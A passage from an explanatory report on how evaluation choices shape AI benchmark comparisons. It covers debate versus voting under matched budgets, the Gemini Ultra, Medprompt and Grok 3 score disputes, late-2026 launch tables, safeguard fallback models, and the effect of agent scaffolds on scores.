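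*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent samples. With three copies, three rounds, a 100-token prompt and 300-token replies, *r* is 0.75 and *k* is 18. The fair opponent is then a vote of 18, although the debate made nine calls. Ferreira and colleagues measured a bigger difference, with debates using 3.4 times as many tokens as the nine-sample votes.

Total tokens can also be the wrong measure, since reading a token usually costs less than writing one. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. Matching total tokens would mainly have penalised the multi-agent teams for repeated prompts, so the study matches the number of tokens the models write, including hidden reasoning. An evaluator who wants to compare monetary cost can weight read and written tokens by price.

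Costs often can't be matched exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a comparison can still be decisive. If a vote costs no more than the pipeline and scores at least as high, the pipeline has no advantage over voting. We can conclude that the pipeline has an advantage only if it outscores a vote that costs at least as much.

### Debate and roles under a fixed budget

In an early study, Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting, using GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set. Debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while voting scored 82.5% with three responses and 88.2% with nine. Wang, Jain and colleagues later tested several strategies on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, with up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting beat debate and Reflexion, a method of repeated attempts and self-criticism, on every benchmark except HotpotQA, where it did about as well.

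Their debates used six copies of the model, so the first six calls were equivalent to a vote among six independent answers. After that, each further call helped the debate less than it helped the vote, and the copies' answers became less varied with every round. Copies that read one another's answers can converge on the same error, which a vote cannot correct. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small Llama model, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer at the end of the debate for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

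In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that over five rounds of debate, a small Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, but rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. In their main comparison, which averaged accuracy over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer scored 67.0%, a two-round debate 71.5%, and a vote over the debaters' first-round answers 74.7%. The vote needed half as many calls as the debate, which had to produce those same answers before any discussion began.

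Reasoning models make another budget possible. Tran and Kiela set an equal limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes before its answer, for one model and for several pipelines. The questions required the models to combine several facts. These are averages over four models and two benchmarks:

| Thinking tokens allowed | One model | Planner and workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
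| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

On average, the pipelines beat a single call only at a budget of 100 tokens, where the models hardly reason. Much of that lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose thinking budget Google's software controls only loosely. Tran and Kiela found that, under the same nominal limit, the Gemini models showed more reasoning text across several calls than in one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat a single call on one of the two benchmarks at every budget, by 5 points at 5,000 tokens, so this may be a real exception that the averages hide.

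Agent tasks give the widest range of results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark, the teams scored 17.0% to 34.6% and the single agent 56.8%. Financial research splits into searches that agents can run in parallel, while crafting is a short sequence of steps. In PlanCraft, the coordinator assigned jobs such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

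Kim and colleagues report that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. They matched the maximum number of iterations, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* notes that the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the coordinated team 27.7. Part of the 28-point gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain this way, because extra computation should not have hurt performance.

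*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi) collects results from nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer, but in 53 of these it had no advantage over a baseline that also took several samples. Only 15 of those 53 gains over the greedy answer were clearly larger than chance. Six of the nine studies were designed to test multi-agent claims sceptically, so these counts don't show how often such systems fail in general.

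Some results favor debate or multi-agent pipelines, but most of the gains are small. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate slightly beat voting on average, with many of its wins offset by losses. In a pilot on value-added tax, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) lengthened a single agent's prompt to match the token count of a role-based pipeline, and the single agent still scored 6.5 points lower. The pilot had 40 cases, so the gap amounts to fewer than three cases, and the study calls the result inconclusive.

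Long debates can also look worse than they are because the transcript grows each round. Once it fills the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the model has no room to answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points in one comparison. Rerunning the affected debates with a larger window removed almost all of the difference.

### Different models and divided evidence

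Copies of one model tend to share its errors, so mixing models should make a team's errors more varied. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models. The teams' debates averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine samples from the same three models averaged 89.4%. Mixing models can help a good deal, and a vote is enough to get that benefit without a debate.

There is more reason to use debate when the agents hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of the Llama model different parts of the evidence for each four-option question, arranged so that the part they all shared pointed to a wrong option. Debate scored 18.2%, and a vote over 30 separate samples, at about the same cost, scored 1.0%. Both scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing, while one call with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The copies mentioned all their private evidence on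 only 6% of questions. If the evidence fits in one prompt, putting it all there is far better than dividing it among agents.

A single model can also have trouble using the evidence in its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in a model's context with random ones, the planner-and-workers pipeline beat the single call. With 30% replaced, the single call was still ahead. This suggests that pipelines are useful for very noisy inputs, though few real documents are that damaged.

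### Tests that expose errors

Revision works better when something outside the model can reveal a mistake. A test suite or calculator lets the system reject a bad change, which lowers *s*, and an error message shows the model what to repair, which raises *a*. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback where it exists, for example by running a program and showing the model the result.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI provide feedback of this kind. Each gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program-writing loop works as follows:

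1. The model writes the rule as a program.
2. The scaffold runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
3. If they differ, the model receives the mismatch and writes another version.
4. When a program reproduces the examples, or the budget runs out, the scaffold applies the best program to the new grid.

The examples serve the same purpose as the answer key in the 2023 experiments, and using them is legitimate because they come with the puzzle. They are an imperfect test, since a wrong program can fit two or three examples by chance.

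Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call such procedures refinement loops in *ARC Prize 2025* and consider them the defining theme of the 2025 competition. Refinement loops had already done well on the first version of the benchmark. In the 2024 results from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, program-writing systems by Jeremy Berman and Ryan Greenblatt scored 53.6% and 43%, while leading models scored between 4.5% and 18% in a single attempt.

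On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best refinement system that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 was Poetiq's, which used Gemini 3 Pro and scored 54% at $30 per task. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq had earlier announced a score above 60%, using Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. These scores are no longer near the top. LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* listed GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in June 2026.

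The 16-point lead over Opus 4.5 doesn't measure what the loop contributed, because the two systems used different models and one cost almost 14 times as much. Spending more also doesn't guarantee a better score. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, reports that o3-pro cost eight times as much per task as o3 on ARC-AGI-1 but scored lower, at 59.3% compared with 60.8%.

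To isolate the value of revision, an evaluator would have to give the baseline the same tests and budget as the loop. The baseline would use one model, here Gemini 3 Pro, to write as many independent programs as $30 buys, and submit the output of one that fits the examples. If the loop solved more puzzles than this baseline, feedback from failed attempts would be helping the model. If both solved the same number, the gain would come from sampling and checking, and the feedback step would be unnecessary.

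## When each developer picks its own method: Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

A developer launching a model usually wants to show that it beats a rival's model, and has to decide how to test both. In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, with a score of 90.04% on MMLU. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compares this with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4%. It also calls Ultra the first model to reach the level of human experts, which Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated at 89.8%.

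The two headline scores came from different procedures. Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question, while OpenAI had used a five-shot prompt. With a five-shot prompt, Ultra scored 83.7%, or 2.7 points below GPT-4. Google printed that figure in the same table, along with the 87.29% it got by running its 32-sample method on GPT-4. Readers of the full table could therefore compare the two models under either method.

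### A vote with a way out

Google calls its method uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes *k* chains of thought (32 for Ultra), each ending in an answer letter.
2. The scaffold finds the most common letter and the share of samples that chose it.
3. If that share reaches a threshold, the scaffold submits the letter.
4. If it doesn't, the scaffold ignores all the samples and submits the model's greedy answer, which is the letter the model finds most likely without any written reasoning.

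Suppose the threshold is 60%. If C is the answer in 24 of the 32 samples (75%), the scaffold submits C. If C is the answer in only 13 (41%), the scaffold submits the greedy answer, which may be a different letter. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions.

The idea behind the method is that written reasoning may lower accuracy when a model keeps reaching different answers. This is plausible for MMLU, where many questions test recall.

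In an appendix to *Gemini*, Google compares three methods on both models:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chain-of-thought samples, no routing | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 samples with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini by 2.7 |

GPT-4 leads under two of the three methods, but its lead with greedy decoding is about 28 questions out of 14,042, which is best treated as a tie.

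It may seem odd that Ultra could combine a method that scores 84.0% with one that scores 85.0% and get 90.0%. Let *u* be the share of questions on which agreement falls below the threshold. Routing changes the submitted answer only on those questions, so

routed score − vote score = *u* × (greedy accuracy − vote accuracy on those questions).

For Ultra, routing beat the vote by 5 points. If a fifth of the questions fell below the threshold, Ultra's greedy answers to them must have been 25 points more accurate than its votes. On the other four-fifths, the votes must have been 7.5 points more accurate than the greedy answers, since routing also beat greedy answers by 6 points overall. Low agreement was therefore a very good sign that Ultra's greedy answer was more likely to be right than its vote. For GPT-4, low agreement was no help, and routing scored the same as the vote.

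A gain of this kind shows that Ultra could answer more questions correctly than either simpler method revealed. It also shows that Ultra's reasoning led it to wrong answers on many questions it would have got right by answering immediately. If its reasoning had been more reliable, the routing would have raised its score less.

### Was the routed comparison fair?

Google has a reasonable case. It applied the routed method to both models and tuned the threshold for each. Tuning one threshold on a separate set of questions is also unlikely to produce a false gain of five points. If the aim is to compare each model at its best using only these three methods, Gemini wins by 90.0% to 87.3%.

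But other methods were available. Google proposed the routing method while evaluating its own model, then tried it on GPT-4. It did not report a similar search for a method that suited GPT-4. Tuning the threshold for each model treats the models equally within the routing method, but Google still chose that method.

The claim that Ultra outperformed human experts is weaker. Ultra passed the estimate of expert accuracy, 89.8%, by only 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, and only with routing. It fell about five points short under the other two methods. Ultra would have answered about 84% of the exam questions correctly for someone who typed them in and asked for a letter.

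Other rows of Google's tables had similar mismatches. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, Google reported a lead of more than five points over GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Ultra's 62.4% came from a vote over 32 samples, and GPT-4V's 56.8% from one attempt. With one attempt, Ultra scored 59.4%, which reduces its lead to 2.6 points and leaves it ahead in four of the six subject areas instead of five. On GSM8K, according to the table, Ultra's 94.4% came from a vote over 32 samples and GPT-4's 92% from fine-tuning (extra training) and five worked examples, although the text describes both scores as results of the same technique.

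### Medprompt

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied the same month with Medprompt, a better procedure for GPT-4. Microsoft's researchers had designed the three-part procedure for medical exam questions, but found that it also worked on other subjects.

The first part chooses the exemplars. MMLU's standard prompt uses the same five for every question in a subject, but Medprompt searches a collection of solved questions for those most similar to the new one. To find them, software converts each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about a drug dose would then come with solved questions about doses.

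The exemplars also need written reasoning, which is slow and expensive to get from experts, so Medprompt has GPT-4 write it. Medprompt keeps an explanation only if its final answer matches the answer key. This removes many bad explanations, but not those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Finally, Medprompt asks the question several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes a vote based on the text of the options instead of their letters. Models sometimes favour a particular position. If a model picks the first option whenever it is unsure, five votes with the options in a fixed order will all go to the same option, and voting can't correct the answer if that option is wrong. Shuffling spreads those votes over several options, so if the model also leans towards the correct answer, that answer is more likely to win.

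| Model and method | Model calls per question | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five-shot | 1 | 86.4% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt | 5 | 89.1% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt | 20 | 89.56% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt+ | 31 | 90.10% |
| Gemini Ultra, routed | 32 samples, plus a greedy answer | 90.04% |

Medprompt+ adds a second, simpler type of prompt and a policy for combining the two sets of answers. The policy relies on GPT-4's judgement and on its confidence in each candidate answer, calculated from token probabilities. Microsoft noted that Google had used a related method to combine complex and simple queries. OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide these probabilities, so most outsiders could not immediately reproduce the 90.10% score.

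Five calls produced most of the improvement, adding 2.7 points to the five-shot score. Another 26 calls and the second prompt type added only one more point. But the baseline is doubtful. Microsoft's chart lists 86.4% as the five-shot score of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the same score OpenAI had published for the original version months earlier. Microsoft probably reused the old figure, in which case some of the 2.7 points may come from changes to the model.

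Microsoft described 90.10% as the highest score ever achieved on the full MMLU. It beat Ultra's score by 0.06 points, or about eight questions. That lead is too small to separate the two systems, because a score of 90% on 14,042 questions has a margin of error of about half a point, and Gema and colleagues later estimated that more than 6% of the questions are faulty.

The reply did show that 87.3%, GPT-4's best result in Google's appendix, was well below what better prompting could get from it. It did not show which model was better at its best, because Microsoft could not try Medprompt on Ultra, which Google had announced but not yet released. (Prompting of this kind also lost much of its importance once OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, overtook Medprompt.)

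Microsoft also tested GPT-4 with simple prompts on the other benchmarks Google had reported. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 95.27% with no worked examples in the prompt, while Ultra scored 94.4% from a majority vote over 32 sampled answers. GPT-4's lead is within the margin of error for a test of 1,319 questions, but it needed far fewer calls.

On MATH, Microsoft reported 68.42% for GPT-4 with no exemplars. Google had tested GPT-4 in November with four exemplars and got 52.9%. The results differ by more than 15 points, although the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4. Microsoft then compared its 68.42% with Ultra's four-shot 53.2%. It had chosen the prompt for GPT-4 but kept Google's prompt for Gemini, which is much the same fault as Google's but in GPT-4's favor.

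### Grok 3 and the missing votes

A similar argument broke out in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3 and claimed that it beat OpenAI's best available reasoning model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives scores of 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. Both scores used "cons@64" (consensus at 64), a majority vote over 64 answers. xAI's chart did not include a cons@64 score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

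Tech Edition reports that both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts, and that the larger one also scored slightly below OpenAI's o1 at medium effort. Data Phoenix also gives a score of 77.3% for Grok 3, probably from first attempts. If so, the vote raised its score by 16 points, or about five questions on a 30-question exam.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had also published misleading charts. Tech Edition points out that those charts mostly compared OpenAI's models with each other. Even if Babuschkin was right about them, his reply didn't show how o3-mini-high would have scored with 64 votes. An independent researcher did something more useful and compiled a chart of nearly every model's score at cons@64.

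xAI's later comparisons gave readers more to work with. For Grok 4, Scientific American reported three scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that uses several agents. The nearest rivals were Google's Gemini Pro at 26.9% and OpenAI's o3 at 24.9%, both with tools. The 44.4% overstates the model's lead, but the comparison with tools on both sides still leaves Grok 4 almost 12 points ahead.

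By August 2026, xAI had become more generous to its rivals. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post about the launch of Grok 4.6, found that competitors held the best score in seven of the ten rows of xAI's table. For each competitor, xAI used the best self-reported or publicly available result. This prevents a poorly run test by xAI from lowering a competitor's score, but one row can then mix scores obtained with different prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

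### The small print in late 2026

Two recent launch tables show how the practice has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accompanied that model's release in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* followed in November. Neither table relies on majority votes. The differences are now mostly in reasoning effort, scaffolds and safeguards, and the companies disclose many of them in notes:

| Row and source | Scores | What matched | What did not |
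|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra 88.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9% | One attempt per task | Nothing disclosed |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, Fable 5 53.5% | Benchmark version | Astra had extra instructions on writing clean code |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Anthropic) | Fable 5.2 49.1%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% | Benchmark version | Extra-high effort for Fable, medium for Gemini |
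| CyScenarioBench (Anthropic) | Mythos 5.2 76.3%, GPT-6 Cyber 61% | Benchmark name | Each company's models faced different tasks |

The CyScenarioBench row cannot support a ranking, because differences between the tasks could account for the entire 15-point gap. The FrontierCode 2.0 row gives little indication of how Gemini would do at its highest effort. In the FrontierCode 1.1 row, the mismatch probably helped Astra, which still scored slightly lower. OpenAI took the extra instructions from its coding product, Codex, and states that it did not optimise them for the benchmark.

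### Equal effort, unequal budgets

Anthropic reports each model's score at the highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort. These rules can give different results because the highest effort does not always score best. OpenAI's rule also favors scores raised by chance. If a model were equally good at six effort levels, and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of the six would be about 1.3 points too high on average.

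Nor does the highest effort mean the same amount of work for different models. On its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, Artificial Analysis measured these budgets at the "max" setting:

| | Output tokens for the index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 275 million | $26.54 | 44.1 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 million | $6.24 | 19.2 minutes |

The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The index changes over time, so the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same tasks, but a fivefold difference in tokens is too large to ignore. Scores at maximum effort compare what each model can do with as much reasoning as its developer allows, but a customer with a fixed budget would need scores at equal cost.

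### One row, two scaffolds

OpenAI's most striking result in September was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The launch table gives 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, which changes two settings. The other two scores came from ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

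OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described those settings in July. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old parts of the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the reasoning between moves and dropped old parts of the record without summarising them. OpenAI argued that its models train with these settings and that customers use them, so a test without them understates what the models can do.

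That is a good reason to report a score with the settings on, but not to compare it with rivals' scores with them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested Astra both ways, and other results fill in most of the table:

| | ARC Prize's standard scaffold | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |

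The 99.95% for Opus 5 comes from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* by Strands Agents, whose developers were promoting their own scaffold. It may not be strictly comparable with ARC Prize's figure for Astra. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is large with the standard scaffold but disappears with the others, where both models are close to the maximum. Astra seems to be a real improvement over Sol in either column, but a much smaller one than a jump from 7.8% to 99.9%.

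TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% without the footnote or any mention of the different scaffolds. ARC Prize now reports results from both types of scaffold and labels them. It considers the standard scaffold better for comparing models, and the developer's scaffold better for finding out how a model performs with the features built for it.

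### Which model answered?

Because of safeguards, a model's benchmark score can now partly measure a different model, a problem Google and Microsoft did not face in 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When these flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of an earlier version of Fable could not readily tell which model they were getting, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%.

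Evaluators handle this differently. Anthropic leaves the safeguards on for most of its table but reports Mythos scores for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI used Mythos scores for Fable in two rows, let Opus 5 answer the questions Fable 5.1 refused in a health benchmark, and left Fable out of three science benchmarks because it refused most of the questions. Each choice can be defended, but the resulting scores measure different things. Mythos scores are most relevant to what the model can do, while scores with the fallback are most relevant to what an ordinary customer gets.

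The effect of leaving out individual tasks is harder to judge. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) includes OpenAI's note that Fable's results exclude nine tasks that a fallback model had answered. If a benchmark had 100 tasks and Fable solved 55% of the other 91, its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 50% to 59%, depending on the missing nine. With 1,000 tasks, the missing nine could change the score by less than one point. The cost comparison also depends on Fable's effort setting, because a lower one might have produced a similar score for far less money.

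Two developers can publish different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic reported 68.1% for it in November. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points more than GPT-6 Astra, which would put it at about 73.6% based on OpenAI's figure or 77.1% based on Anthropic's. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, so a reader relying on OpenAI's September table would rank it above GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra's result a new high, which fits the higher estimate.

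## Agent benchmarks: how much of the score comes from the scaffold

Gaps like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 have led some researchers to conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model. Others have swapped scaffolds on coding tasks and found almost no change in accuracy. Much of the disagreement arises because they compared different scaffolds.

### One bug report, step by step

*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold as three procedures. *C* builds the text that the model reads from the current state *s*, *U* carries out the model's action and updates the state, and *T* determines when to stop. At step *t*,

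*cₜ* = *C*(*sₜ*), *aₜ* ~ *π*(· | *cₜ*), (*oₜ*, *sₜ*₊₁) ~ *U*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*),

where *π* is the model's distribution over replies, *aₜ* is the action it chooses and *oₜ* is the resulting output. The loop repeats until *T* ends it.

Suppose a calendar library crashes when a yearly event falls on 29 February. An agent might fix the bug like this:

1. The scaffold puts a copy of the project in a sealed-off container and sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a description of its tools.
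2. The model asks to search the code for "yearly". The scaffold runs the search and adds the output to the record.
3. The model reads the most likely file and writes a short script that reproduces the crash.
4. It edits the code so that the event moves to 28 February, and the script now runs without crashing.
5. It runs the project's own tests. One fails, because the edit also moved the event in leap years, so the model corrects it.
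6. The model signals that it has finished, and the benchmark runs tests that the model has not seen.

The tools affect how easily the model can do each of these things. The small scaffold mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Claude Code and its open-source rival OpenCode also have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each scaffold sends the model its instructions and tool descriptions at every step. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this text at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

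Scaffolds differ in how they manage context as the record grows. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold never shortens the record, so an attempt ends when the record no longer fits in the model's context window. This ended 11 of 45 attempts in one of Liu and Han's runs with a small Qwen model. Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise old steps, ran out of context in at most one attempt, but a summary can leave out a detail that the model needs later.

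Retries matter when something goes wrong partway through an attempt. If a reply reaches its length limit in the middle of an edit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In one set of runs, 34 OpenCode attempts ended on a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed.

In the calendar example, the model ran the project's tests without the scaffold requiring it. Other scaffolds build in such checks, or have a separate copy of the model review the work. The stopping rule also matters, because an agent that stopped after step 4 would have submitted a broken fix. Scaffolds usually end the run when the model signals that it has finished or when the run reaches its limit on steps, tokens or time.

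### The largest gaps

A model's scaffold gap is its best score minus its worst across scaffolds on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maximum differences, not typical ones. Public leaderboards contain even larger gaps:

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
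|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 42.2% (CORE-Agent) | 77.8% (Claude Code) | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| o4-mini, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 6% (generalist) | 54% (SWE-Agent) | 48 |

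Zhang and colleagues took the SWE-bench Pro scores from a leaderboard published by the vendor Morph. With SEAL, the benchmark's standard scaffold, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other. Switching scaffolds changed Opus 4.5's score by almost twice the gap between first and sixth place. But this was not a controlled test, so different budgets or settings may also have contributed to the change.

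The other rows come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs every test on the same infrastructure and so removes many accidental differences between them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes its first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-problem subset, the leaderboard compares SWE-Agent, whose interface is designed for editing code, with a generalist scaffold meant for many kinds of task.

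GPT-5 solved 23 of these problems in SWE-Agent and six in the generalist scaffold. The lower score is poor evidence about GPT-5's coding ability, because the same model solved 17 more problems with a better interface. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. Errors can also inflate scores. Kapoor's team excluded one customer-service scaffold after finding, through automated log analysis, that leaked data had invalidated its results.

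*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 cases, mostly from this leaderboard, in which the same model ran in two scaffolds. The median gap between the two scores was 15.6 points. Scaffolds built for a benchmark beat generic ones in 34 of 36 comparisons. The median gap was 31 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini but only 8 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark whose scaffolds are more alike.

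The overall median is a poor estimate of the effect of an average scaffold change. For entries from SWE-bench's own archive, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest-scoring one, which makes the gaps as large as possible. The same few scaffolds also appear repeatedly, so one weak general-purpose scaffold can produce many large gaps.

"Specialised" and "generic" are also imperfect labels. Donahue calls CORE-Agent a generic baseline in one place and a specialised scaffold in another. According to Kapoor and colleagues, CORE-Agent specialises in working with code repositories, and the team behind CORE-Bench made it. On that benchmark, where agents must reproduce the results of published papers, Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by 35.6 points with Opus 4.5. A well-built general product can therefore do much better than an older scaffold designed for the task.

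### The GAIA study

Leaderboard entries differ in many ways at once, so a planned experiment should be more informative. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions before running five models in three scaffolds. The test used 53 GAIA questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each.

ReAct, the simplest of the scaffolds, is a single loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles. The planner suggests steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends the work back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out under a fresh prompt.

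These are the Level 2 results, leaving out attempts that a particular software error ended:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap if those errors count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
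| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

The main result is Opus's gap of 28 points, which falls to 14 if the errors count as wrong answers. These errors occurred only with the Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own published software could not read.

Counting the errors as wrong answers penalizes the scaffold for a fault in Anthropic's software, but leaving them out may remove harder questions that needed more web pages. Opus got 180 of 258 attempts right with planner-actor-rater, and the error ended another 43. The gap is therefore between 14 points, if all 43 would have failed anyway, and 31 points, if all would have succeeded.

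In a third analysis, Starace included only questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once, and again found a 14-point gap for Opus. This result is inconclusive because the analysis still counted failed attempts on those questions as wrong.

The scaffolds' unequal tools are a bigger problem for interpreting the result. ReAct had to operate a web browser page by page, while both planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect both a different loop and different tools. Opus's scores in the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, were only about one point apart. Better search may explain most of its gain.

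The study's cleanest comparison is between the two planning scaffolds. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, or 20 points higher if errors count as wrong. Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. When a scaffold suits one model better than another like this, it is called a model-scaffold interaction. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would favour one of the two models.

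Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to save money. A model that reasons before each action can already plan and check its work, so a separate planner or rater might add less. The study's results apply to these models with reasoning off, but most people would turn it on for hard tasks.

GPT-5.5's six-point gap may be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst scores can't be negative, so random variation tends to push it above zero even if the scaffolds are equally good. None of the three pairwise differences for GPT-5.5 on Level 2 was statistically significant.

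Making more tool calls did not bring better results. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the planning scaffolds averaged 8.8 and 6.4. When a tool call failed, ReAct still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the planning scaffolds. Part of the difference may again come from the tools, since a browser gives an agent more pages to click through and more ways to get stuck.

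### Studies that found little difference

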